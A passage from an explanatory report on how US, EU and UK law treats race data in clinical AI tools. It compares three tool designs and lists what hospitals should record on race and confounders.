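Adjusting for race as a confounder corrects bias in the statistical sense, but it is unclear whether it does so in the Act's sense, because lawmakers were mainly concerned with unrepresentative data and discrimination. The duty to delete race data is also a problem for developers, who need it again when they evaluate the tool on later patients. The ban on passing the data to others makes it harder for hospitals to pool their records. The GDPR's exceptions for research and health care are probably a safer legal basis for ordinary confounding adjustment.

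Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI and to systems that are not high-risk. Developers should check the current text before relying on the dates or the exception.

### The United Kingdom

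British law keeps the GDPR's special categories. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to process data on ethnicity to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person. Under this rule, a hospital could check whether its tool works equally well for each ethnic group. It would need another legal basis, such as research or health care, to use ethnicity in training or in the advice itself.

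The Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination on grounds that include race but not income. Organisations can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct race discrimination generally has no such defence. Direct discrimination requires less favourable treatment, though, and recommending a different but equally good first drug to Black patients, as the 2019 blood-pressure guideline for England aimed to do, is presumably not less favourable. Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality, and those in Scotland and Wales must consider socio-economic disadvantage when making strategic decisions.

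### Three designs

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three versions of a treatment tool. The first takes the patient's race as an input. The second includes race in the adjustment set but doesn't take it as an input when deployed. The third comes from a hospital that never collected data on race. The table shows how the rules apply to each version.

| | Race as an input | Race in training only | Race never collected |
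|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful unless the use is discriminatory; the hospital must identify the tool and reduce the risk | No specific federal restriction | No race input to identify; the general ban on discrimination still applies |
| European Union | Needs a GDPR exception; must not treat an ethnic group less favourably | Needs a GDPR exception and proof that race is necessary | No ethnic data to justify, unless stand-ins reveal ethnicity; indirect discrimination is still unlawful |
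| United Kingdom | Needs a legal basis; must not treat an ethnic group less favourably | Needs a legal basis, such as research | As in the European Union |

The first design has the most legal risk because two patients who differ only in race can receive different advice. A hospital can reduce this risk by showing that the difference improves care for both groups. The diabetes model that uses ethnicity has better evidence of this kind than most tools, although that evidence is weakest for Black patients.

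None of these laws prohibits the second design outright, and it fits them fairly well. It keeps race out of individual advice, and its statistical reason for collecting race matches the European requirement of necessity. The developer still has to check whether any decision factors stand in for race, especially in Europe.

In the United States, the third design is now the easiest to defend, because a hospital without race data has no race input to explain and cannot discover a disparity. But if race was a confounder that the other variables do not capture, this design gives the least trustworthy estimates. American law therefore gives hospitals a reason to choose a tool that may be worse for their patients. The AI Act gives developers a reason to collect race data, because it requires them to look for bias and they can hardly look for racial bias without it. But many European hospitals do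 not record ethnicity, so developers may find it difficult to comply.

### What health systems should record

The law leaves many details of record-keeping to hospitals. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (JMIR AI), Runquist (2026) advises hospital leaders to set up governance before they deploy a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The paper includes a pre-purchase checklist, template contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a variable in a model. The contract clauses will become more important if the federal disclosure requirement disappears.

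Using criteria to decide whether to keep race in a model is more careful than removing it automatically. Were et al. (2025) note a growing number of recommendations to remove race from health AI models, but a hospital should record separately whether race belongs in the adjustment set and whether it belongs among the decision factors. The six questions that Gorenshtein and colleagues proposed are a reasonable starting point for the decision factors.

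In Britain, the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent organisation, published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* in September 2026. According to *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (NHS Race and Health Observatory, 2026), the report calls for patients from diverse communities to take part early in the development of AI. *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) reports that the Observatory wants anti-racism requirements, which are currently only recommendations, to become mandatory.

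According to Digital Health Insights, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, calls on hospitals in its blueprint to document where training data came from and which populations the data represent, and to publish a plain-language equity report every quarter.

The table separates legal duties from advice.

| What to record or do | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools have inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability, and how the hospital reduced the risk | Section 1557 | The efforts are binding in the US; a written record is the obvious way to prove them |
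| Whether race or social factors are inputs | US health-software certification | Binding on developers of certified software; withdrawal proposed |
| Why race data were necessary to correct bias | EU AI Act | Binding on developers who use the exception, once the high-risk duties apply |
| How a policy affects equality | UK Equality Act | Considering the effects is binding on public bodies |
| Why race or ancestry remains in a model | Runquist | Advice |
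| Whether diverse communities took part early | NHS Race and Health Observatory | Advice |
| Where training data came from, with quarterly equity reports | NAACP | Advice |

None of the binding items requires a hospital to record income or insurance as a confounder. Hospitals should record them anyway, because a later reviewer cannot tell from the deployed tool whether the developer adjusted for them. A useful entry would state when staff recorded the variable, how many patients had missing data for it, whether it was in the adjustment set, and how the estimates changed without it. Small hospitals may not have the staff to check all this. Runquist suggests a tiered approach for them. They could at least require the vendor to supply the entry before signing a contract.
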